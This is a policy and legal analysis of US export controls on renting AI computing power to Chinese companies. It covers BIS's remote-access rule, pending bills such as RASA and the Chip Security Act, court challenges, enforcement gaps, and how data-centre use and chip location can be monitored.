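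BIS's rereading is easier to reconcile with its 2009 letter than it first appears, because the letter concerned the provider's service, whereas the violation BIS now alleges would usually lie in the earlier shipment of chips to the provider. The word "for" also gives BIS's reading some support. Indosat reportedly bought its 32 racks only after it had secured INF Tech as a customer, so in everyday English one could say that it bought them for INF Tech.

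The 2023 preamble is a bigger problem. The commenter had warned that China might gain access to the equivalent of "supercomputers" through IaaS, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster*. BIS answered that it was still considering how to regulate, and did not say that the rule it was publishing already covered a customer using most of a data centre. Because the comment was about supercomputers, BIS cannot easily say now that it thought the question was only about small customers on shared machines.

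Lawyers at the time understood the new phrase "to or for", in the companion rule on foreign-made chips, as a way to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) gave this explanation on the day BIS released the rule.

In May 2025, BIS published a policy statement on training AI models for Chinese companies, but again did not explain its reading. If a licence was already required whenever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre, that statement was the obvious place to say so.

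Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data centres "significant but contestable". They are plausible where an operator ordered a cluster for one Chinese customer, but weak where it bought the chips first and found the customer later. A supplier could not have worked out the 50 percent threshold from the words "for an entity" in either case.

BIS has also not made clear what the 50% is a percentage of. The passage Holland & Knight quotes refers to the capacity of the data centre. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026) describes the test as covering the exclusive or primary user of "the item", and raises the question of whether companies can still rent bare-metal servers to Chinese customers. A bare-metal customer rents a whole physical machine instead of a share of one. If a Chinese company rents ten such servers in a building with a thousand, it uses 1% of the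 data centre but 100% of those ten machines.

### An operator with a 60 percent customer

Suppose a Japanese operator signed a lease with a company in Beijing in early 2024 and then bought 2,000 H100s. Since the summer of 2024, the Beijing company has used 1,200 of them, or 60 percent. The server maker knew about the lease when it shipped the machines.

On the industry's reading of the old rules, nobody did anything wrong, because the chips went to a Japanese company in Japan and the lease was a service. The operator's problem began on 19 November 2026, because 1,200 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 19.0 million, over the 12 million threshold in § 744.24. It has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut the customer's lease to 757 chips.

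Under BIS's interpretation, the server maker needed a licence in 2024 because it shipped the chips knowing they were for a restricted company. Reducing the lease now would bring the operator into compliance with the new rule but would not undo the old violation. BIS would expect the server maker to disclose the sale, and the operator would have to ask whether it may keep using the machines.

The result changes if the operator bought the chips in early 2024 with only Japanese customers in mind and met the Beijing company that autumn. The server maker could not have known about a lease that did not yet exist. BIS would have to argue that the operator itself made a transfer when it signed the new customer. That would conflict directly with the 2009 letter, which told providers they did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

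The two controls also measure different things, so a lease can fall under either one without the other:

| Operator's H100s | Rented to one Chinese company | Aggregate TPP rented | More than half, as in BIS's reading of § 744.23? | More than 12 million, as in § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 9.5 million | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 19.0 million | Yes | Yes |
| 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 31.7 million | No | Yes |

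The 50 percent test has no stated minimum size. An operator with 16 H100s could exceed 50 percent by renting nine to a Chinese start-up, although the new rule allows a rental more than eighty times as large without a licence.

### The Remote Access Security Act

RASA would add remote access to the three activities ECRA already covers. BIS could then regulate it directly, issue licences for it and punish violations, without having to identify an export or transfer. The House of Representatives passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A 2024 version had stalled in the Senate.

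According to Freshfields, remote access under the bill occurs when a foreign person, connected over a network from another location, uses an item subject to US jurisdiction. The definition also requires at least negligence about the item being accessed remotely. The bill itself restricts nothing, and BIS would decide which items, countries and uses need a licence, if it considers the control necessary for national security.

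Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Chris Coons are also backing the Senate version, S. 3519, which is considerably narrower, as a comparison by IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) makes clear:

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on BIS's control list |
| Users | Foreign persons | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including Hong Kong and Macau |
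| Services | Access over any network, apparently including finished software | IaaS only |

IAPS criticises the Senate bill for covering only IaaS and leaving out platform as a service (PaaS), in which the provider also runs the machines and supplies the tools, and the customer brings its data and model. A Chinese developer could train the same model on the same chips through either service. IAPS recommends adding PaaS, including managed services for training and running AI models.

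The Senate's definition of users may have a similar gap. It depends on where a company is located or headquartered and whose jurisdiction it is under, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might fall outside it. The 2026 rule, by contrast, takes the ultimate parent into account.

The House bill raises the opposite worry, that if BIS can license access to software running on somebody else's computer, it can also license access to AI models. IAPS points to a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the controls for military intelligence and defined the export as sending the model out of the country. It was unclear whether that included a foreigner who queries a model without receiving its weights. Anthropic shut off access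 to the models, so it seems to have assumed it did. The House bill would probably give BIS a firmer basis for such an order.

RASA had not become law by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its analysis. Freshfields had suggested in July that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill, which usually passes. But the Senate failed on 14 July to open debate on its version of that bill, and the House approved its own on 22 July by only 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. MeriTalk does not list RASA among the House bill's technology provisions, and no attempt to add it since then has become public. Bills not passed by the end of this Congress on 3 January 2027 expire and must be reintroduced.

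The one other statute the President could try is IEEPA, the emergency powers law behind the 2024 proposal on cloud customers' identities. It can apply even when no item moves. But it applies to people and property under US jurisdiction, so it suits rentals from Oracle better than a lease between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one.

### Does asking for a new law concede the point?

WilmerHale notes that BIS supported RASA before issuing the rule, apparently because it believed it needed the change. If so, the agency has claimed a power that it had asked Congress to grant.

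The statute's history makes it harder to argue that the government has this power. Congress passed ECRA in 2018, nine years after BIS said that supplying computing capacity was outside the EAR and four years after BIS applied the same reasoning to software. Congress could have added services to the statute but did not. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco as a drug, partly because the agency had denied having that power for decades and Congress had legislated with that in mind. A lawyer challenging the remote access rule would probably cite that case.

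But RASA would give BIS much more power than the rule claims. Under the bill, BIS could regulate rentals inside the United States, where there is no export, and leases on chips whose use never changes. BIS could therefore want the bill even if it already has the narrower power the rule claims. Supporters also describe the bill as clarifying BIS's authority, and legislators often pass such laws to avoid years of litigation. Judges tend to give little weight to bills that have not passed, since a bill can stall for reasons unrelated to its merits.

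BIS's description of the new rule as a logical extension of existing controls fits § 744.24 fairly well, since that section is still a control on hardware. The description fits the rereading of § 744.23 less well. BIS's support for RASA also weakens that rereading the most, because if BIS had believed it already controlled the biggest rentals, it would presumably have told Congress so or charged someone.

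### Who wrote the rule

BIS named the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the President's staff for foreign and security policy) as the rule's authors. Agencies often rewrite each other's drafts before publication, but the agency that signs a rule normally presents it as its own. With the Treasury and Commerce secretaries openly at odds over chips for China, BIS appears to be trying to distance itself from the rule.

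The National Security Council's role probably does not make the rule invalid. Congress gave the power to the President, the Council works for the President, and BIS did issue the rule. Under ordinary administrative law, a challenger could argue that BIS signed another department's text without exercising its own judgement, but ECRA rules out most such arguments.

The practical effect may be larger. BIS has to interpret a rule that it says others wrote, and how to count customers under it is still unsettled. The Commerce Department normally reviews licence applications with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The Treasury does not regularly take part, so officials who did not write the rule may decide how strictly it applies.

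### Going to court

People who challenge a federal regulation in court usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike the rule down if the agency exceeded its powers, gave poor reasons or failed to consult the public first. ECRA exempts export controls from nearly all of that Act, which is why BIS could put the remote access rule into force on the day of publication and ask for comments afterwards.

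A company can still sue on two grounds, that BIS violated the Constitution or that it acted *ultra vires*, meaning clearly beyond its legal powers. An *ultra vires* claim is very hard to win. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, brought one after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, arguing that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights reasons. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS had disregarded a clear limit in the statute. An operator challenging § 744.24 would face the same test, and ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer makes a clear violation difficult to show.

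American chip and server makers are the best placed to sue because they lose sales and the Constitution protects them. Foreign companies generally cannot claim constitutional rights for what they do abroad. But the American companies need BIS's goodwill to get their licences. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider raising their concerns through trade associations and the comment process, which is cheaper and safer than suing. BIS could drop or limit the 50 percent test in the final rule.

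Congress can also cancel a new regulation by a joint resolution, which needs either the President's signature or a vote of both chambers to override a veto. Congress is very unlikely to do this, because the House voted 369 to 22 for broader powers.

A company has much better arguments if BIS tries to punish it for an old lease. Due process requires fair notice of what the law forbids. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of an overtime rule, partly because the department had let an industry follow a different practice for decades and the new reading would have created large liabilities for past conduct. Three years of tolerated rentals is a shorter record, but a supplier could also produce the 2009 letter and BIS's own words from 2023. A criminal conviction would be even harder to win, because prosecutors would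 have to prove that the supplier broke the law wilfully.

BIS can avoid that test by never taking such a case to a hearing. A supplier that needs licences for its next generation of servers may prefer to disclose an old sale and settle, and then no judge would rule on what "for" meant in 2023.

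## What does the rule leave open, and can compliance be checked?

The remote access rule does not require a licence for every rental of computing power, and BIS will struggle to detect some of the rentals that do need one. An operator may rent 700 H100s to its only Chinese customer without a licence but needs one to rent out 800, and the two leases look the same from outside the data centre.

Unlike goods, which pass through customs once, a lease can change every month. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) therefore describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time.

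### Data centres in the United States

A Chinese company can still rent any number of chips in Virginia or Texas, because § 744.24 covers only foreign data centres. This is potentially the largest gap. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in their database, although the database covered only a small part of the world's large AI clusters.

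Chinese companies probably use a small share of it. American developers compete for the same chips, and the risk of US intelligence gathering may put Chinese customers off. Officials can also object informally, as they reportedly did to Oracle's lease with Tencent in South-East Asia.

Congress could close this gap by passing RASA. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, seems closer to becoming law but would probably leave the gap open. It would mainly block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that it would also restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies, but describes these provisions as covering overseas data centres. Even without a ban, the identity checks the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would give officials some idea of how much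 computing power Chinese companies rent in the United States.

### Small rentals from many operators

A restricted company can rent from several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each. Tencent would need about 46 operators to replace Datasection's first 15,000 Blackwell chips, and ByteDance would need more than 100 to replace its planned cluster in Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100-equivalents abroad. Replacing all of them would take about 1,350 leases of 757 H100s each.

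There are probably not enough suitable operators for that, though the gap would be much larger if BIS decided to count each customer separately.

Small clusters in different places are also a poor substitute for one large cluster. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, the training took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a fiftieth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed. Methods for training across distant sites are improving, so this obstacle may not last.

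BIS could add up a customer's rentals if every operator reported how much it rented to restricted companies, including rentals below the threshold, much as Heim and Egan proposed in 2023.

### Customers whose owners are hard to trace

Under the rule, operators are expected to check who owns their customers, but an audit of shareholders can miss a company that controls a customer in another way.

Megaspeed's funding shows how this might happen. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, paid about $4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in South-East Asia. In return it received a claim on some of their assets, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. The same person said such prepayments were common in the industry. A lender with such a claim may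 have a lot of influence over an operator without owning any shares in it. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the blacklisting.

Nobody has published an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent through concealed ownership. Small leases are the easiest to disguise. At $1.60 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $10.6 million a year, which a new start-up with outside investors could plausibly pay. A lease on 10,000 would cost $140 million a year, and an unknown company with that much money should make an operator suspicious. Public registers of companies' real owners and checks on where a customer's money came from would help operators detect concealed ownership.

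### Finished models supplied as a service

A restricted company that only wants to use a model can pay a developer to run it and send back the answers, without renting chips. The preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, narrows this gap by covering a data centre whose customer is "providing SI models" to a restricted company. But this applies only if the supply exceeds 12 million TPP, which is enough to serve many users.

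Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so each token needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. A cluster at the threshold can do 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Assume it achieves only 10% of that, since memory often slows this kind of work:

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.10 ÷ (7.4 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1 million tokens a second

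That is about 88 billion tokens a day. A company with 10,000 employees, each using a million tokens a day, would use about a ninth of that. If BIS counts only the chips that serve a customer, most business users will stay far below the threshold. If it also counts the chips that trained the model, many more could exceed the threshold.

Customers can also train their own models on the answers they receive, a technique called distillation. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists "algorithmic theft" among the dangers that justify the rule, but § 744.24 does not restrict distillation as such. Some developers have chosen to limit access to their models. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned from China. Neither kind of restriction affects models whose weights are already public, since anyone can download them.

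### Chips outside US jurisdiction

Few advanced chips fall outside BIS's legal authority. The agency kept its worldwide rule on foreign-made chips when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule, and these chips remain subject to the EAR even after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign server, as National Law Review explains. In May 2025 BIS warned that even Huawei's Ascend chips probably fall under US rules because of the American technology used to make them.

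The rule is hard to enforce because US officials cannot inspect Huawei's customers in Shenzhen. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese-made chips supply nearly as much computing power as rentals abroad. Their makers are short of chips for now, but could undermine the rule by supplying large numbers to data centres in South-East Asia.

The Match Act, a bill intended to prolong the shortage, would further restrict chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. According to Eastland, legislators have softened a ban on servicing machines already in China to a licence requirement.

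### What an operator can see

An operator does not have to read a customer's data to learn a good deal about the customer:

| Record | What it can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and identity papers | Who signed, and which owners the customer declares | Undeclared owners, and the customer's own customers |
| Payments | Which account pays, and how far in advance | Who supplied the money |
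| Chip-hours and cluster size | How much computing the customer uses, and how many chips work together | Whether several accounts serve the same company |
| Network traffic | Whether chips exchange data mainly with each other or with outside users | The content, and the real location of someone who connects through another country |
| Power and chip sensors | How hard the chips work, and whether their loads rise and fall together | The purpose of the work and who benefits |

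Nvidia's own software already collects much of this information so that operators can find faults. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, by Jacobs, lists chip utilisation, memory bandwidth, traffic between chips and short power spikes among the things the software measures. A customer that rents whole machines may refuse to run such software, but the operator can still measure the machines' electricity use and network traffic.

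The first three rows matter most for § 744.24, because the licence requirement depends on who has access and to how much. It makes no difference whether a Chinese company uses 1,000 H100s to train a model or to run one. The kind of work matters if the customer claims the exemption for recommender systems, or if BIS grants a licence that allows some uses and forbids others. It can also be a reason to question a small developer that suddenly starts a very large training run.

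Operators that share machines between customers have a harder task. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that work may move between connected sites and that intermediaries may hide who ultimately receives the computing power.

### Can an operator recognise a training run?

A large training run looks different from a chatbot service. All the chips work on the same model and exchange results at short intervals, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. Meta reported that these swings could change a data centre's power consumption by tens of megawatts during Llama 3 training. A training cluster also sends out comparatively little data. A chatbot's chips work in smaller groups, answer requests from outside and are usually busier in the daytime.

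The best-known public test of automatic recognition is *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), by Tang, Chen and colleagues. They labelled more than 3,000 jobs from a university computing cluster by type of neural network. Programs had to identify the type from about a minute of sensor data, such as chip utilisation, memory use, temperature and power. The best standard methods were right roughly nine times in ten.

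This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than checking compliance in practice because the jobs were small, their types were known in advance, and nobody was trying to disguise anything. It also covered only which kind of network a job used, not whether a large cluster was training a model or serving users. No public research seems to have established an error rate for customers with a reason to mislead the operator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examined monitoring devices for AI clusters and concluded that much of the technology still had to be built or stress-tested.

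Newer methods also make training harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the scores they receive. During the long periods when it is producing answers, the cluster can look as if it is serving users.

Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because most customers are innocent. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 large leases hide a forbidden training run, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 9 leases that hide a forbidden run and 99 that don't. Watching a cluster for weeks would remove some random errors, but it wouldn't help with legitimate work that always looks like training. A flag could justify asking a customer questions, but it would hardly justify refusing service.

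Customer checks fail more often for ordinary reasons. Note 3 relies on the operator's own checks, but an operator that depends on one customer's rent has little incentive to find out that the customer is Chinese. A large American provider does not guarantee disclosure either, as the case of Amazon and Shenzhen University showed.

### What outside checks can find

A government or supplier that does not want to rely on the operator can check for itself. Most of the available methods are better at finding missing chips than at finding hidden customers:

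| Check | Can it reveal missing chips? | Can it reveal a hidden Chinese renter? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes, on the day of the visit | Only with access to contracts, payments and usage records |
| Location verification | Yes, and repeatedly | No |
| Supplier's conditions | Sometimes | Sometimes, if the supplier can audit customers |
| Whistleblower | Yes | Yes, but only if somebody comes forward |

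Singapore has made the clearest offer to host inspections. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November 2026 that the government could facilitate US checks on companies there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but Wong said it knows exactly how data centres there deploy their chips. CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'* reports that he later spoke of finding "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said Singapore was also reviewing its own monitoring.

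Most chips sold through Singapore end up elsewhere, so a similar offer from Malaysia would probably be worth more to BIS.

Singapore has already helped with one such visit, the June 2025 check at Megaspeed, but the visit did not settle what happened there. The two governments had not coordinated well beforehand. Singapore began an inquiry in February 2025 and realised only around June, when BIS asked to visit, that the Americans were interested too, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Singapore later asked the American server maker Supermicro for information and received very little.

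Inspectors also need more than building-level information to detect a breach of the rental threshold. Five GB200 racks exceed 12 million TPP and draw about 600 kilowatts. For comparison, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and reassigned 68.4 megawatts of capacity. The five racks would use less than 1% of that. Inspectors might find an undeclared hall full of chips from its electricity bills, but they couldn't use those bills to tell whether an operator had rented five racks to the wrong customer.

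### Verifying where a chip is

Location verification can use the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a chip an unpredictable number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a response from there would take 26 milliseconds even over a perfect connection. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make the signal travel faster than light. The method therefore works well for proving that a chip is near a given place, provided nobody has stolen the chip's secret signing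 key.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence estimates locations partly from such delays. An open-source program that operators install on their servers sends measurements to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, Fleet Intelligence can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The article does not mention that feature for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The software cannot switch a chip off.

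Operators could originally decline to use Fleet Intelligence, so Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. Nvidia then reportedly required it of South-East Asian companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if all of them were Blackwell chips, they would make up only about 1% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Nvidia has not announced a deadline or any penalties for operators that refuse.

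Congress may require some form of verification through the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The bill would also make chipmakers report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

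The department could accept inspections or statements from companies as that mechanism, instead of a location signal. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text provides only for "periodic" audits, which would let an operator move evidence before a visit. Rehman compares this with nuclear inspections, where surprise is essential. The objection is sound for smuggled servers and also applies to rentals, since an operator can cut off a customer before the inspectors arrive, although billing records are harder to remove.

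The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could meet it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its own requirement of 30 November makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

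On 3 December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill, together with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts, to the annual defence bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved the plan. The three measures were not yet law, but their chances were good because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

None of this would reveal a rental, because a chip leased to ByteDance sends the same location signal as one leased to a hospital. Jacob Helberg, the US Undersecretary of State for Economic Affairs, said that where a chip sits "answers only half the question", according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. Officials also need to know who is using the chip from abroad.

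### Nvidia's 51 percent condition

Nvidia can put pressure on operators without going to court, because they need its next generation of chips. In the summer of 2026, it reportedly demanded that operators sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The Financial Times cited five people as sources, according to World Journal's *Nvidia突祭限制令 要求資料中心客戶的中國業務「不得過半」*. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026).

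For most large operators, Nvidia's condition is much looser than the government's rule. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies under Nvidia's condition, but would need a licence to rent them more than 757. Nvidia's limit is stricter only for operators with fewer than about 1,545 H100s, because 49% of their chips is below BIS's threshold.

The condition also resembles BIS's test of whether a restricted company is the primary user of a data centre. If Nvidia measures the share in computing power at each site, an operator that keeps its Chinese business below half cannot have a Chinese customer using most of a site's computing power. But TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* describes it as a share of revenue. If the limit is company-wide, an operator with 6,000 chips in one data centre and 4,000 in another might let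 Tencent use all of the smaller site and still meet it.

Nvidia's record is a reason not to rely on the company alone to check compliance. Megaspeed had become an official Nvidia cloud partner, reportedly helped by its relationship with Alibaba. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in the autumn of 2026 that Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs, but a count does not show who is renting them. Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer role and promised physical inspections after delivery, but it still earns money from every operator it approves.

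### Blacklists and threats against countries

Officials use the Entity List to punish companies they already suspect. BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms on 23 November 2026, its first additions since October 2025. In the meantime, the government had held off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed by The Business Times. An operator might reasonably have concluded that it ran little risk of being blacklisted.

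Lawyers may also argue about what the new listings cover. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that they lack the usual footnote extending a ban to certain foreign-made goods. BIS replied that any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now illegal, wherever the manufacturer is (Gulf News, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*). BIS is probably right about Nvidia's chips, because its worldwide rule already covers them. But the footnote would have removed any doubt about other products.

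Listing a data-centre company cuts off its future supply of chips but lets it keep the ones it already has. Listing a customer does less, because under the reasoning of the 2009 letter, renting computing power to a listed company does not count as sending it an item, and § 744.24 sets no lower threshold for listed companies. Listing DeepSeek would therefore not necessarily have stopped it from renting 700 H100s in Japan.

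In the rule, BIS also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion". It says it may restrict imports, toughen licensing, and add the people and companies involved to the Entity List or impose temporary export bans on them. These threats probably help explain why South-East Asian governments promised to cooperate so quickly.

But BIS has not said what counts as tolerating evasion. It is unclear, for example, whether Malaysia does so by leaving leases out of its permit rules. Import restrictions would hurt exporters with no connection to data centres, and an angry government could refuse the inspections that BIS needs. The threat of restrictions is more useful for persuading governments to change their laws than for catching a particular operator.

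### How much can BIS check?

BIS has a small budget for a worldwide task. Congress gave it about $191 million a year in fiscal 2024 and 2025, and about $235 million for fiscal 2026. Apex's reported prepayment for computing capacity was nearly eighteen times that. In 2024 the agency had fewer than 600 employees to write rules, review licences and investigate violations for every controlled product. It had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered both South-East Asia and Australia.

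In the years before the rule, BIS usually completed between 1,000 and 1,500 end-use checks a year, on goods ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. If 100 foreign data centres had large Chinese customers and BIS visited each four times a year, those 400 visits would use roughly a quarter to two-fifths of that capacity. Each visit would also take longer than an ordinary check, since inspectors would have to understand leases, ownership and usage logs as well as count machines.

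The rule will give BIS new information, including the monthly reports on American companies' chips in the five countries and whatever operators disclose in licence applications, but BIS staff will still have to read it. An operator that neither applies for a licence nor buys new chips may send BIS nothing.

Employees could fill part of this gap, because they know who their company's customers are. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected with their help, or $12 million to $36 million on a $120 million penalty, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, which would add to the small agency's workload. The House had not yet voted on the bill when the Senate passed it.
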